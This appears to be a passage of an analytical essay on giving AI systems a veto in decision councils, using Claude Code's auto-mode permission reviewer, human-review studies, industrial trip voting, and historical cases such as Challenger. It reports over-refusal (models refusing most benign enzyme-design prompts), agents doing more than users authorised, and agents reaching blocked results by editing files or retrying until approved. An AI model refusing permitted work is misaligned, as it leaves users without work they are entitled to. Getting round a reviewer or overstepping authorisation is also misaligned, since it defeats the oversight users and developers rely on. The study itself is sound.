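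Suppose that avoiding review at the example company costs $400, and that the value of proposals to the people who make them is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. The board alone wrongly blocks 2% of sound proposals, so a bypass would pay only for a proposal worth over $20,000, and none is worth that much. Adding the AI's veto raises the false-block rate to 6.9%, so a bypass pays for any proposal worth more than about $5,800, which is 42% of them. The company could remove the incentive by raising the cost of a bypass to $690 or by cutting the false-block rate to 4%.

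These numbers are invented, and many people follow rules even when they would gain by breaking them. Still, the incentive to avoid review is strongest where the AI wrongly blocks work most often. In the protein-design tests, four Claude models refused 83.6% of benign prompts about designing enzymes. At that rate, a team working on enzymes would have reason to avoid review for anything worth more than about $480.

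### How much bypass cancels the gain

The board and the AI together catch 92% of the harmful proposals they review, while the board alone catches 60%. If a share *x* of harmful proposals escapes all review, the company catches 0.92 × (1 − *x*) of the total. This falls to 60% when *x* = 1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.92, or about 35%, and the AI's veto then no longer prevents any extra harm.

The table assumes that harmful and sound proposals escape equally often, and that nobody bypassed the board before the AI joined.

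| Proposals that escape all review | Harmful proposals that go ahead, out of 20 | Sound proposals blocked, out of 980 | Extra sound proposals lost per extra harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 68 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 61 | 9 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 54 | 13 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 47 | 32 |
| 35% | 8 | 44 | No extra harm stopped |
| Board alone, no bypass | 8 | 20 | – |

When 35% of proposals bypass the council, the company suffers as many harms as it did without the AI and loses about 24 more sound proposals a year. The veto can stop being worthwhile well before that point, because the council still blocks some of the sound proposals it reviews.

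The gain disappears sooner if harmful proposals are more likely than sound ones to avoid review. If they are three times as likely, the gain is gone once 12% of all proposals avoid review, and if they are five times as likely, it is gone at 7.5%. If they are only half as likely, the gain lasts until 69% of proposals avoid review.

Harmful proposals may escape review more often than harmless ones. People who know that a proposal is harmful expect the council to block it 92% of the time, so those who do not give up have a strong reason to avoid review. Harmful proposals might also escape more often when nobody means any harm, because the subjects that an AI refuses most, such as work on pathogens, probably include the most dangerous ones. But people with something to hide may be more afraid of being punished for avoiding review. No one has measured how often people bypass an AI veto on a council,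 and a company cannot easily check, because it has not reviewed the proposals that escaped.

A bypass does less damage if a proposal skips only the AI and the board still votes on it. If 35% of proposals skip the AI, the council catches about 81% of harmful proposals (0.65 × 92% + 0.35 × 60%). The figure falls to about 68% if the directors do not know which proposals the AI has seen and have relaxed their own standard because they rely on it.

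### A bypass in the open

When a veto holder is wrong and nobody can persuade it, going around it may be the only remedy. The General Assembly's procedure for doing so has safeguards that dismissing a hospital alert lacks. Many states have to support an emergency session, the debate is public, and each state's vote is recorded. Since 2022, the Assembly has also had a standing mandate to debate each Security Council veto, which does not overturn the veto but makes casting one less comfortable. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the Assembly debated a veto by China and Russia against a US-backed panel of experts on sanctions against Iran.

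A bypass that takes effort discourages people from using it for trivial proposals. Whether a bypass helps also depends on which proposals get through. With the AI's veto, the example company blocks about 68 sound proposals and 18 harmful ones a year. Suppose an open bypass lets through half of the sound ones and 5% of the harmful ones. The company regains 34 sound proposals and suffers about one more harm, which is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than 37 times as bad as a false block. If the bypass lets through half of both, the company regains fewer than four sound proposals for each extra harm. By the board's original standard, a missed harm is about six times as bad as a false block, so the company would be better off without that bypass.

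When a bypass is recorded, the council can check how the proposal turned out, which it could not have learned if the veto had held. If most of the bypassed proposals on one subject turn out well, the AI is probably too strict on that subject. When a bypass is secret, the council can't make this check, and the directors still believe that every risky proposal has gone through review.

A bypass that operates openly can still do harm if the wrong people control it. Poland's confederations had public founding acts and recognised procedures, but foreign powers still used them to legalise the partitions. Making a bypass difficult or risky to use can also favour the powerful. If only senior managers are in a position to defy the AI, the proposals that escape its veto will be the ones those managers want, sound or not.

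## A deployed example: AI permission checks in coding tools

Many software developers already work with an AI veto. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has a language model agent that edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. The tool originally asked the user to approve most of these actions, but many users avoided the prompts or stopped reading them. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and can block them before they run. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August.

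### How users avoided the old prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a single command. Anthropic calls the loss of attention to repeated prompts "approval fatigue".

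Many users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

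These users were themselves the reviewers, so they were avoiding the interruptions rather than a strict veto holder. People may therefore bypass a review that almost never blocks anything if it takes up enough of their time and they can switch it off with one setting.

### Two objections to block an action

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent in auto mode can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, partly because developers can review such edits in their version history. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

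That model first makes a quick check, answering only yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it approves, the action runs. If it objects, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Claude Code blocks the action only if the model objects again.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did more than the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program) might delete some from a shared server when the user meant only local copies.

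| | Acceptable actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

Requiring both checks to object raises the blocking quorum from one to two. The slower check overturns about 95% of the quick check's wrong objections, but also about 11% of its correct ones. If the example company's AI reviewer had these error rates, adding the slower check would save about 79 sound proposals a year and let through about two more harmful ones, or 38 sound proposals saved for each extra harmful one.

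The slower check makes the system more lenient, but it also helps it distinguish overeager actions from acceptable ones. In the bell-curve model, the quick check alone would catch about 59% of overeager actions if its threshold were set to block only 0.4% of acceptable ones. The two checks together catch 83%. Both checks use the same model and the same material, so their objections are not independent, and the improvement probably comes from the extra reasoning. The slower check adds little computation because it runs only after the quick check objects.

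The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 9% to 30%. Both rates come from the March version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the opposite rule, under which one objection is enough to block a request. It tested other models on 1,215 requests with known answers under formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. When the researchers also required a second model's approval, that model stopped the one wrong approval but vetoed another 171 lawful requests. If they had blocked requests only when both models objected, all 171 would have gone through, but there would have been at most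 18 more wrong approvals.

### What the reviewing model reads

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into approving an action. Withholding peers' messages could similarly have protected the models that changed their verdicts after reading them.

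Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer different information. The reviewer performed worse on the overeager actions when it saw the explanations and outputs. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the agent's actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to that action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits.

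### Tests with unclear permission

Outside researchers found much higher error rates when they deliberately made the user's permission unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on 128 such tasks. It let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. One reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to project files. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing a file, bypassing the veto apparently without intending to. The reviewer allowed 70.3% of the bad actions it did see and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

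Ji and colleagues say their results differ from Anthropic's because they tested unusually ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's rates come from ordinary use.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, as well as OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

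The reviewers often lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. Across the three tools, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were not in the request or anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits and had each reviewer judge the same actions again.

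| Tool | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold alone cannot achieve. The result is a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users may describe their limits badly. Reviewers can also be inconsistent. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, under the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

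A more capable reviewer did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. Opus refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower check. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so the quick check's objections became final and the blocking quorum fell back to one.

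### People and the AI check on the same commands

Anthropic published a study in August comparing auto mode with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

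Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the AI check blocked 937 (89%). The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still would not have stopped the other 11%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the AI had each held a veto, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the AI missed, compared with 13.6% overall. So the testers and the AI tended to miss the same commands, even though they are very different reviewers.

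The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may come from a change in who was still being tested, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify the new default. The article gives no count of the harmless commands that the testers or the AI blocked, so the comparison covers only how often each allowed harmful ones. The testers also were not risking their own code.

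The study cannot show how well a careful person would review a few important decisions. The testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine requests, whereas a company director might have a week to read a single proposal. Users' readiness to reject plans hints that people review better when decisions are larger and less frequent, although some of those rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach.

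However, people don't always judge independently, even when a decision is important. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professionals analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. On four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But when the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

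Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. By the model's grades, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

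### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. It is instructed not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Retries matter because even a low false-block rate makes a false block likely in a long session. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 250 reviewed actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. If each false block ended the session, auto mode would fail on most tasks of that length. With retries, the agent usually just has to make one more attempt.

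Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance at that rate, so when they do occur, the errors probably share a cause. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation explains that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may treat a company's own server as an outsider's. Handing the decision to a person after three blocks gives it to somebody who has that information.

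Retries also give the agent more chances to get a bad action approved. If the reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of such an action will get at least one approved 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the same model is likely to judge similar versions alike. The limit on consecutive blocks does not help if the third version passes.

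A user can overrule most blocks without leaving auto mode, but has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, saying "You can force-push" without naming the branch doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite it. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

If a separate safety filter rejects the reviewer's request for a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action but does not list it among the recent blocks or count it towards the limits of three and twenty blocks. The user may then never learn that the action was blocked without a verdict from the reviewer.

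An unattended run may have no user to ask. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached the limit. Under the current rules, the action stays blocked, but the agent continues with the rest of the task.

### How much a person can review

A system could instead send every doubtful action to a person, but people can review only a limited number. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that employees used interactively. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

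Turan (2026) simulated what happens when a reviewer gets tired in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An AI system scores 125 actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person judges perfectly up to some number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews reaches 20% at the 65th.

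The safest share of actions for the AI to send to the person is between too few, which lets dangerous ones run without the person's review, and too many, which tires the person before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviews before the person tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
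|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending one more harmless action for review therefore leaves reviewers with less attention for a later dangerous one. An AI on a council would cause the same problem if it referred every proposal it slightly doubted to the directors.

The table's result follows from a pattern of fatigue that Turan assumed, not from measurements of real reviewers. He also labelled the actions himself and chose mostly hard cases, two thirds of which he labelled dangerous, so the AI performed poorly and the share of dangerous actions let through was high. Results from Anthropic's testers offer some support for the idea that people get worse as prompts accumulate. But the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. If real reviewers miss that much when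 fresh, sending them fewer actions would not make them reliable.

### How coding differs from a council

Claude Code's reviewer judges many small actions, most of which developers can undo or replace. A false block typically causes a short delay, while one on a council might waste a year of a company's work on a proposal. Anthropic recommends human review for coding actions that could do lasting damage, and describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

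The reviewer also works for one user and mainly checks whether that user authorised the action. If it is unsure, the user can answer in a sentence. No one person can do this for a council, whose members may disagree about what they want. An AI veto holder also has to judge whether a proposal is harmful, which nobody can settle just by stating their wishes, and a reviewer that is good at recognising permission may be poor at making that judgement.

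Developers can also measure a coding reviewer much more easily. Anthropic collected 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The example company, with 1,000 proposals a year, would need ten years to collect as many, and more than two and a half years to see 52 harmful ones. It would also have to wait to find out which proposals were harmful.

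## Vetoes under time pressure

A developer can usually try again after being wrongly blocked, but a council in an emergency may get only one attempt, and even a correct decision can come too late. Whether a veto helps in an emergency depends first on what happens while the council waits.

### Whether a block leaves a safe state

A system is in a safe state if it can wait for a council to review a decision without harm growing in the meantime. A rocket on its launch pad is in a safe state. If a veto holder wrongly blocks the launch, the mission is late, but the crew is alive and the council can vote again tomorrow. If a veto holder wrongly blocks the evacuation of people in the path of a wildfire, the fire keeps getting closer to them while they wait. A veto holder that is worth having for launches could therefore cause deaths in evacuations, even with the same error rates.

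Doing nothing doesn't always lead to a safe state. An overheating chemical plant becomes safe only when somebody or something shuts it down, so a model with omission bias might vote against the action that would make the plant safe. Engineers often avoid relying on a decision by wiring the shutdown circuit so that the plant stops if the circuit loses power, so even a broken wire causes a shutdown.

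Some safe states are also temporary. A diesel submarine can hide underwater only until its batteries are flat, and a patient can wait for an operation only while their condition is stable. A council should therefore ask whether a safe state exists and how long it will last. A wrong block does limited damage if the safe state will last a week and an appeal takes a day, but the same appeal is useless if the safe state will last only an hour.

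### Adding the cost of delay

The earlier calculations weighed missed harms against false blocks. Under time pressure, a council also loses something by waiting for the review, whatever the verdict. For a single proposal, the expected gain from adding a veto holder is

*pcH* − (1 − *p*)*fR* − *Dt*.

Here *p* is the chance that the proposal is harmful, and *c* and *f* are the veto holder's catch rate and false-block rate. *H* is the loss from a missed harm, and *R* is the loss from a false block. *D* is the loss from each hour of waiting, and *t* is the number of hours the review adds. The veto does more harm than good when the last two terms together exceed the first.

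In the example company, *p* is about 0.8% after board approval. The AI catches 80% of harmful proposals and blocks 5% of sound ones. If a missed harm is 18 times as bad as a false block, each review is worth about 7% of the value of a sound proposal, before counting delay. The table shows how long a review could take before the delay cancelled out that gain.

| Value a proposal loses per hour of waiting | Longest review worth having |
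|---|---|
| 0.01% | 29 days |
| 1% | 7 hours |
| 10% | 42 minutes |

If no safe state exists, *R* rises as well as *D*, because blocking a sound proposal leaves people in danger. When *R* is as large as *H*, this AI's veto does more harm than good even if the AI answers instantly, since it blocks 7.5 sound proposals for each harmful one it stops.

But people in a hurry may also make worse proposals. If 20% of urgent proposals were harmful and the two errors were equally bad, the same veto would still be worth having as long as the wait reduced a sound proposal's value by less than 12%. So an emergency alone is not a reason to drop a veto.

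### Waiting for five answers

A council that needs everyone's approval has to wait for its slowest member. Suppose five members all support a proposal, and each takes an hour on average to answer. Suppose also that each member's waiting time is exponential, meaning that a member who hasn't answered is equally likely to do so in the next minute, however long they have already taken.

With five people still to answer, the first reply takes a fifth of an hour on average. Four people remain, so the next takes another quarter of an hour, and so on. The mean wait for all five is

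1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.28 hours.

Waiting for the last member to answer takes up almost half of the average time needed to hear from all five. The chance that any one member answers within two hours is 1 − *e*⁻², or 86%, and the chance that all five do is (1 − *e*⁻²)⁵, or about 48%.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Mean wait | Enough answers within two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 minutes | 98% |
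| 4 | 77 minutes | 86% |
| 5 | 137 minutes | 48% |

With ten members who must all approve, the mean wait rises to only 2.9 hours, but the share of proposals that receive every answer within two hours falls to 23%. Asking members one at a time is far slower than asking them all at once. Five members asked in sequence take five hours on average, and only 5% of proposals receive all five answers within two hours.

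The calculation assumes that members' delays are independent. If an alarm goes off at 3 a.m., all five members may be asleep, and then a majority rule is hardly faster than unanimity.

A council that requires unanimity must wait for every member before approving a proposal, but it can reject one after a single objection. Under majority rule, a council can stop as soon as enough members agree. *EMS* (2026) applies this to panels of language models by asking the agents one after another, starting with those it rates most reliable, and stopping once the result is settled. This saves computation, but a council short of time would do better to ask all the models at once and ignore any answers that arrive after the result is settled.

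*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a system that waits for every agent is only as fast as its slowest one. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), agents that scored each other's answers took about 221 seconds to agree on one request, regardless of how many agents were faulty, while two designs that relied on a leader took longer with each additional faulty agent.

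An AI veto holder that takes nearly four minutes is too slow to stop a machine. But if it starts at the same time as the five busy members, it adds practically nothing to the 2.28 hours they take, because it almost never finishes last.

The delay an AI veto holder adds comes from blocking sound proposals by mistake. Suppose proposers appeal every wrong block and a person takes a day to decide each appeal. If the AI wrongly blocks 5% of sound proposals, appeals add 1.2 hours to their average wait, which is more than the 47 minutes a five-person majority takes to approve one. This average is misleading because the whole delay falls on the 5% that are blocked. Each of them waits an extra day, so it would miss a deadline two hours away.

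### What silence means at the deadline

If some members haven't answered by the deadline, a default decides the result. Suppose the five-member council sets a two-hour deadline, and any member can block.

| Members who would object | Passes if silence blocks | Passes if silence approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% |
| One | Never | 14% |
| Two | Never | 2% |

If silence counts as a block, half of the proposals that everyone supports fail. If silence counts as approval, all of them pass, but a lone objector responds too late to stop a proposal 14% of the time. A shorter deadline makes both problems worse. With a one-hour deadline, counting silence as a block would pass only 10% of unopposed proposals, and counting it as approval would let through 37% of those with one objector.

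NATO makes all its decisions by consensus, without voting, so every member has a veto. When governments need time to settle their positions, the secretary general or a committee chair can circulate a text with a deadline. The text counts as approved unless a member objects in writing before then, according to Leo Michel's 2024 memo for FOI, the Swedish defence research agency. One objection normally sends the text back to a committee.

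A government can accept a decision it could not openly support by letting the deadline for objections pass. In 1999, polls found that 95% of Greeks opposed NATO's intervention over Kosovo. The Greek government kept its forces out of the combat missions but let the deadline pass, so the air campaign went ahead. If the rule had required a recorded "yes", Greece might have vetoed the campaign.

Consensus can also be fast. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the decision had limited immediate effects. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium blocked planning for the defence of Türkiye, which felt threatened by neighbouring Iraq. After several days, Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to a committee where France had no seat, and the committee soon approved it. Two experts quoted in FOI's memo wrote in 2010 that NATO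 was slow mainly because of political disagreement and under-investment, not inefficient procedures. In the terms of veto player theory, they attributed the slowness more to the distance between members' positions than to the voting rule.

Some systems instead leave a request pending. In *SoK* (2026), a study of AI agents that make economic decisions, committees of language models judged 120 requests under different voting rules. Under unanimity, a request stayed pending if any vote was missing. Under majority rule, it stayed pending until more than half of the full membership agreed. Leaving a request pending is reasonable if a safe state exists, but if a flood is rising, it has the same effect as rejecting the request.

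What happens by default when a member doesn't respond in time matters more if one member is an AI, because a model can be silent for reasons unrelated to the proposal. If silence counts as a veto, a server crash blocks every proposal. If it counts as approval, a storm that cuts the network also removes the AI's review when people are making their most dangerous decisions.

Whether a veto holder's silence should block or approve a proposal depends on whether the decision can wait. Silence should block a rocket launch, which can be postponed, and approve an evacuation, where delay endangers residents. But if silence counts as approval, a proposer can avoid objections by circulating a text while potential objectors are asleep.

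### How industrial plants vote to shut down

Chemical plants and refineries have used automatic vetoes for decades. A safety system shuts the plant down, or "trips" it, when enough sensors detect dangerous pressure or temperature. Engineers describe the rule by the number of votes needed and the number of sensors. In a one-of-two system, either sensor can stop the plant, so the blocking quorum is one. In a two-of-three system, at least two sensors must detect a problem.

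A sensor can fail by shutting down the plant when nothing is wrong, or by getting stuck and missing a real danger. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide from the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives illustrative figures for both failures.

| Votes needed to shut down | Dangers missed, per 1,000 | Needless shutdowns, compared with a single sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 33 | The same |
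| One of two | 1.4 | Twice as many |
| Two of two | 66 | About 1,550 times fewer |
| Two of three | 4.3 | About 520 times fewer |

Adding a second sensor with its own veto cuts missed dangers by more than 95% but doubles needless shutdowns. Requiring both sensors to agree before a shutdown does the reverse. Two-of-three voting produces fewer missed dangers and fewer needless shutdowns than a single sensor, and Kenexis reports that it is popular where a plant needs high safety but can't tolerate many needless shutdowns. Requiring a second objection had a similar advantage in the earlier example of five AI reviewers.

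These figures leave out failures that hit several sensors at once. One technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or one frost may block both of their pipes. exida, another safety firm, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of failure. For a one-of-two system, the average chance of missing a danger is

(*λ*ₙ*T*)² ÷ 3 + *λ*꜀*T* ÷ 2.

*T* is the time between tests, *λ*ₙ is the rate at which each sensor gets stuck independently, and *λ*꜀ is the rate at which a common cause disables both. The first term is small because it requires two separate failures in the same interval. The second term is the same as for a single sensor because one event disables both.

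In the guide's example, *λT* for one sensor is 0.066. The formula gives about 1.4 missed dangers per 1,000 if all failures are independent, and 4.5 if a tenth of the failures have a common cause. Common causes account for 3.3 of the 4.5. Adding a third sensor that could also trip the plant by itself would reduce the total only to about 3.4, compared with 0.07 if all failures were independent.

Engineers need to know what share of failures have a common cause, and *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives values for different equipment based on operating experience. AI reviewers that share training data can also fail together, but their shared blind spots are permanent, whereas a technician can repair a stuck sensor.

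Industrial plants differ from councils in two ways that make automatic vetoes easier to justify. Shutting down usually brings a plant to a safe state, and a needless shutdown is obvious at once. A stuck sensor can go unnoticed, so engineers test sensors on a schedule. Testing twice as often halves the risk from common causes and quarters the risk from independent failures. On a council, people may not notice that a sound proposal was wrongly blocked, so scheduled tests of an AI veto holder would have to include some proposals of that kind.

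### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. Witnesses give a more complicated account than the popular version, in which the captain wanted to fire the torpedo but needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If the popular version were accurate, B-59 would be the most important example of a single veto working in an emergency.

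In *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, the journalist Mozgovoi (2002) recorded one version from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was furious and talked of sinking the Americans. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave his version in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. In his account, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower,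 saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, a talk in 1997, he said that a blinded captain could have dived and used his weapons, and did not mention his own part. The submarine commanders had tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Peace News argues that the crew's accounts may be compatible and states that Savitsky needed the consent of the other two senior officers. But even if that rule existed, the accounts describe consultation and persuasion, not a formal vote.

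B-59 is therefore better evidence for having a second person present than for giving that person a veto. Arkhipov helped because he had seen something the captain had not, and a blocked stairway gave him time to mention it. The submarine was also able to survive holding fire, and it recharged its batteries on the surface and slipped away the next day. If the Americans had really been attacking, it might have been destroyed because of the delay.

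### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, objected to launching *Challenger* the next morning. Cold stiffens the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and the forecast was about 26 °F (−3 °C). Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53 °F.

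The contractor's recommendation against launching was in effect a veto. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by it but would not launch over the contractor's objection. NASA could safely postpone the launch, and had already done so that day because of crosswinds.

The veto failed because Thiokol, which held it, withdrew it. The company asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed,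 and nobody spoke. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready, but that night it found itself trying to prove that they would fail. Reversing the burden of proof in this way changes the threshold for a veto. A reviewer who needs evidence of safety might block at a 10% chance of disaster, while one who needs proof of danger might block only above 95%. Boisjoly could say that the cold was outside all their experience, but he had no data to put a number on the risk, so his evidence met only the first standard.

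Accounts differ on how much pressure came from NASA. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, acknowledged that he may have complained about having to wait until April but denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Mason testified that NASA's comments made little difference to him. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

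The officials with the final say also never learned that Thiokol had first recommended against the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected had he known how many engineers were opposed.

An AI veto holder has no contract to lose, so it might have kept objecting when Thiokol's managers gave in. But some models also yield to authority. In the peer-pressure tests described earlier, two small models dropped most of their correct warnings when a supposed senior reviewer called the item safe. Managers could also keep rewording the question until the model approved. A veto is useful under pressure only if the first objection stays on record and reaches whoever makes the final decision.

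### Four governments in a financial crisis

In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) compared how four South-East Asian governments responded to the 1997 currency crisis and counted the veto holders in each. He argued that investors fear both a government that can't change a failing policy and one that can reverse any promise overnight. Their risk should therefore follow a U-shaped curve, highest with very few or very many veto holders and lowest in between.

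| Country | Veto holders | Policy during the crisis | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least six coalition parties | Paralysis | Severe |
| Philippines | President and two chambers | Slow but steady | Mildest |
| Malaysia | Leadership of one party | Repeated reversals | Severe |
| Indonesia | President | Extreme reversals | Worst |

Thailand had no safe state to fall back on when a decision was blocked, so each veto left a larger problem to solve. In March 1997, the government ordered ten weak finance companies to raise more capital within 60 days. Several senior politicians had interests in those companies and used their places in the coalition to stop the plan. The central bank kept the companies open with emergency loans while spending its reserves to defend the currency. By 5 August, the government had suspended 58 of the country's 91 finance companies, and support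 for 16 of them had already reached about 10% of national income.

In Indonesia, nobody could stop President Suharto from acting or from changing his mind. He responded quickly at first, with very high interest rates, spending cuts and the closure of 16 banks. He then let 15 large projects go ahead after the government had postponed them or put them under review. His son, whose bank had closed, took over another. The central bank lent huge sums to failing banks, which undid its own tight policy. The economy shrank by 13% in 1998.

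The Philippines made decisions late but kept to them. Congress repeatedly missed target dates for a tax reform before passing it in December 1997. The Supreme Court struck down a law on oil prices in November 1997, and the government did not replace it until early 1998. But the president could cut spending by 25% without asking Congress, and the central bank could raise interest rates and tighten banking rules on its own authority. So the Philippine record may be as much evidence for exempting urgent decisions from vetoes as for having three veto holders.

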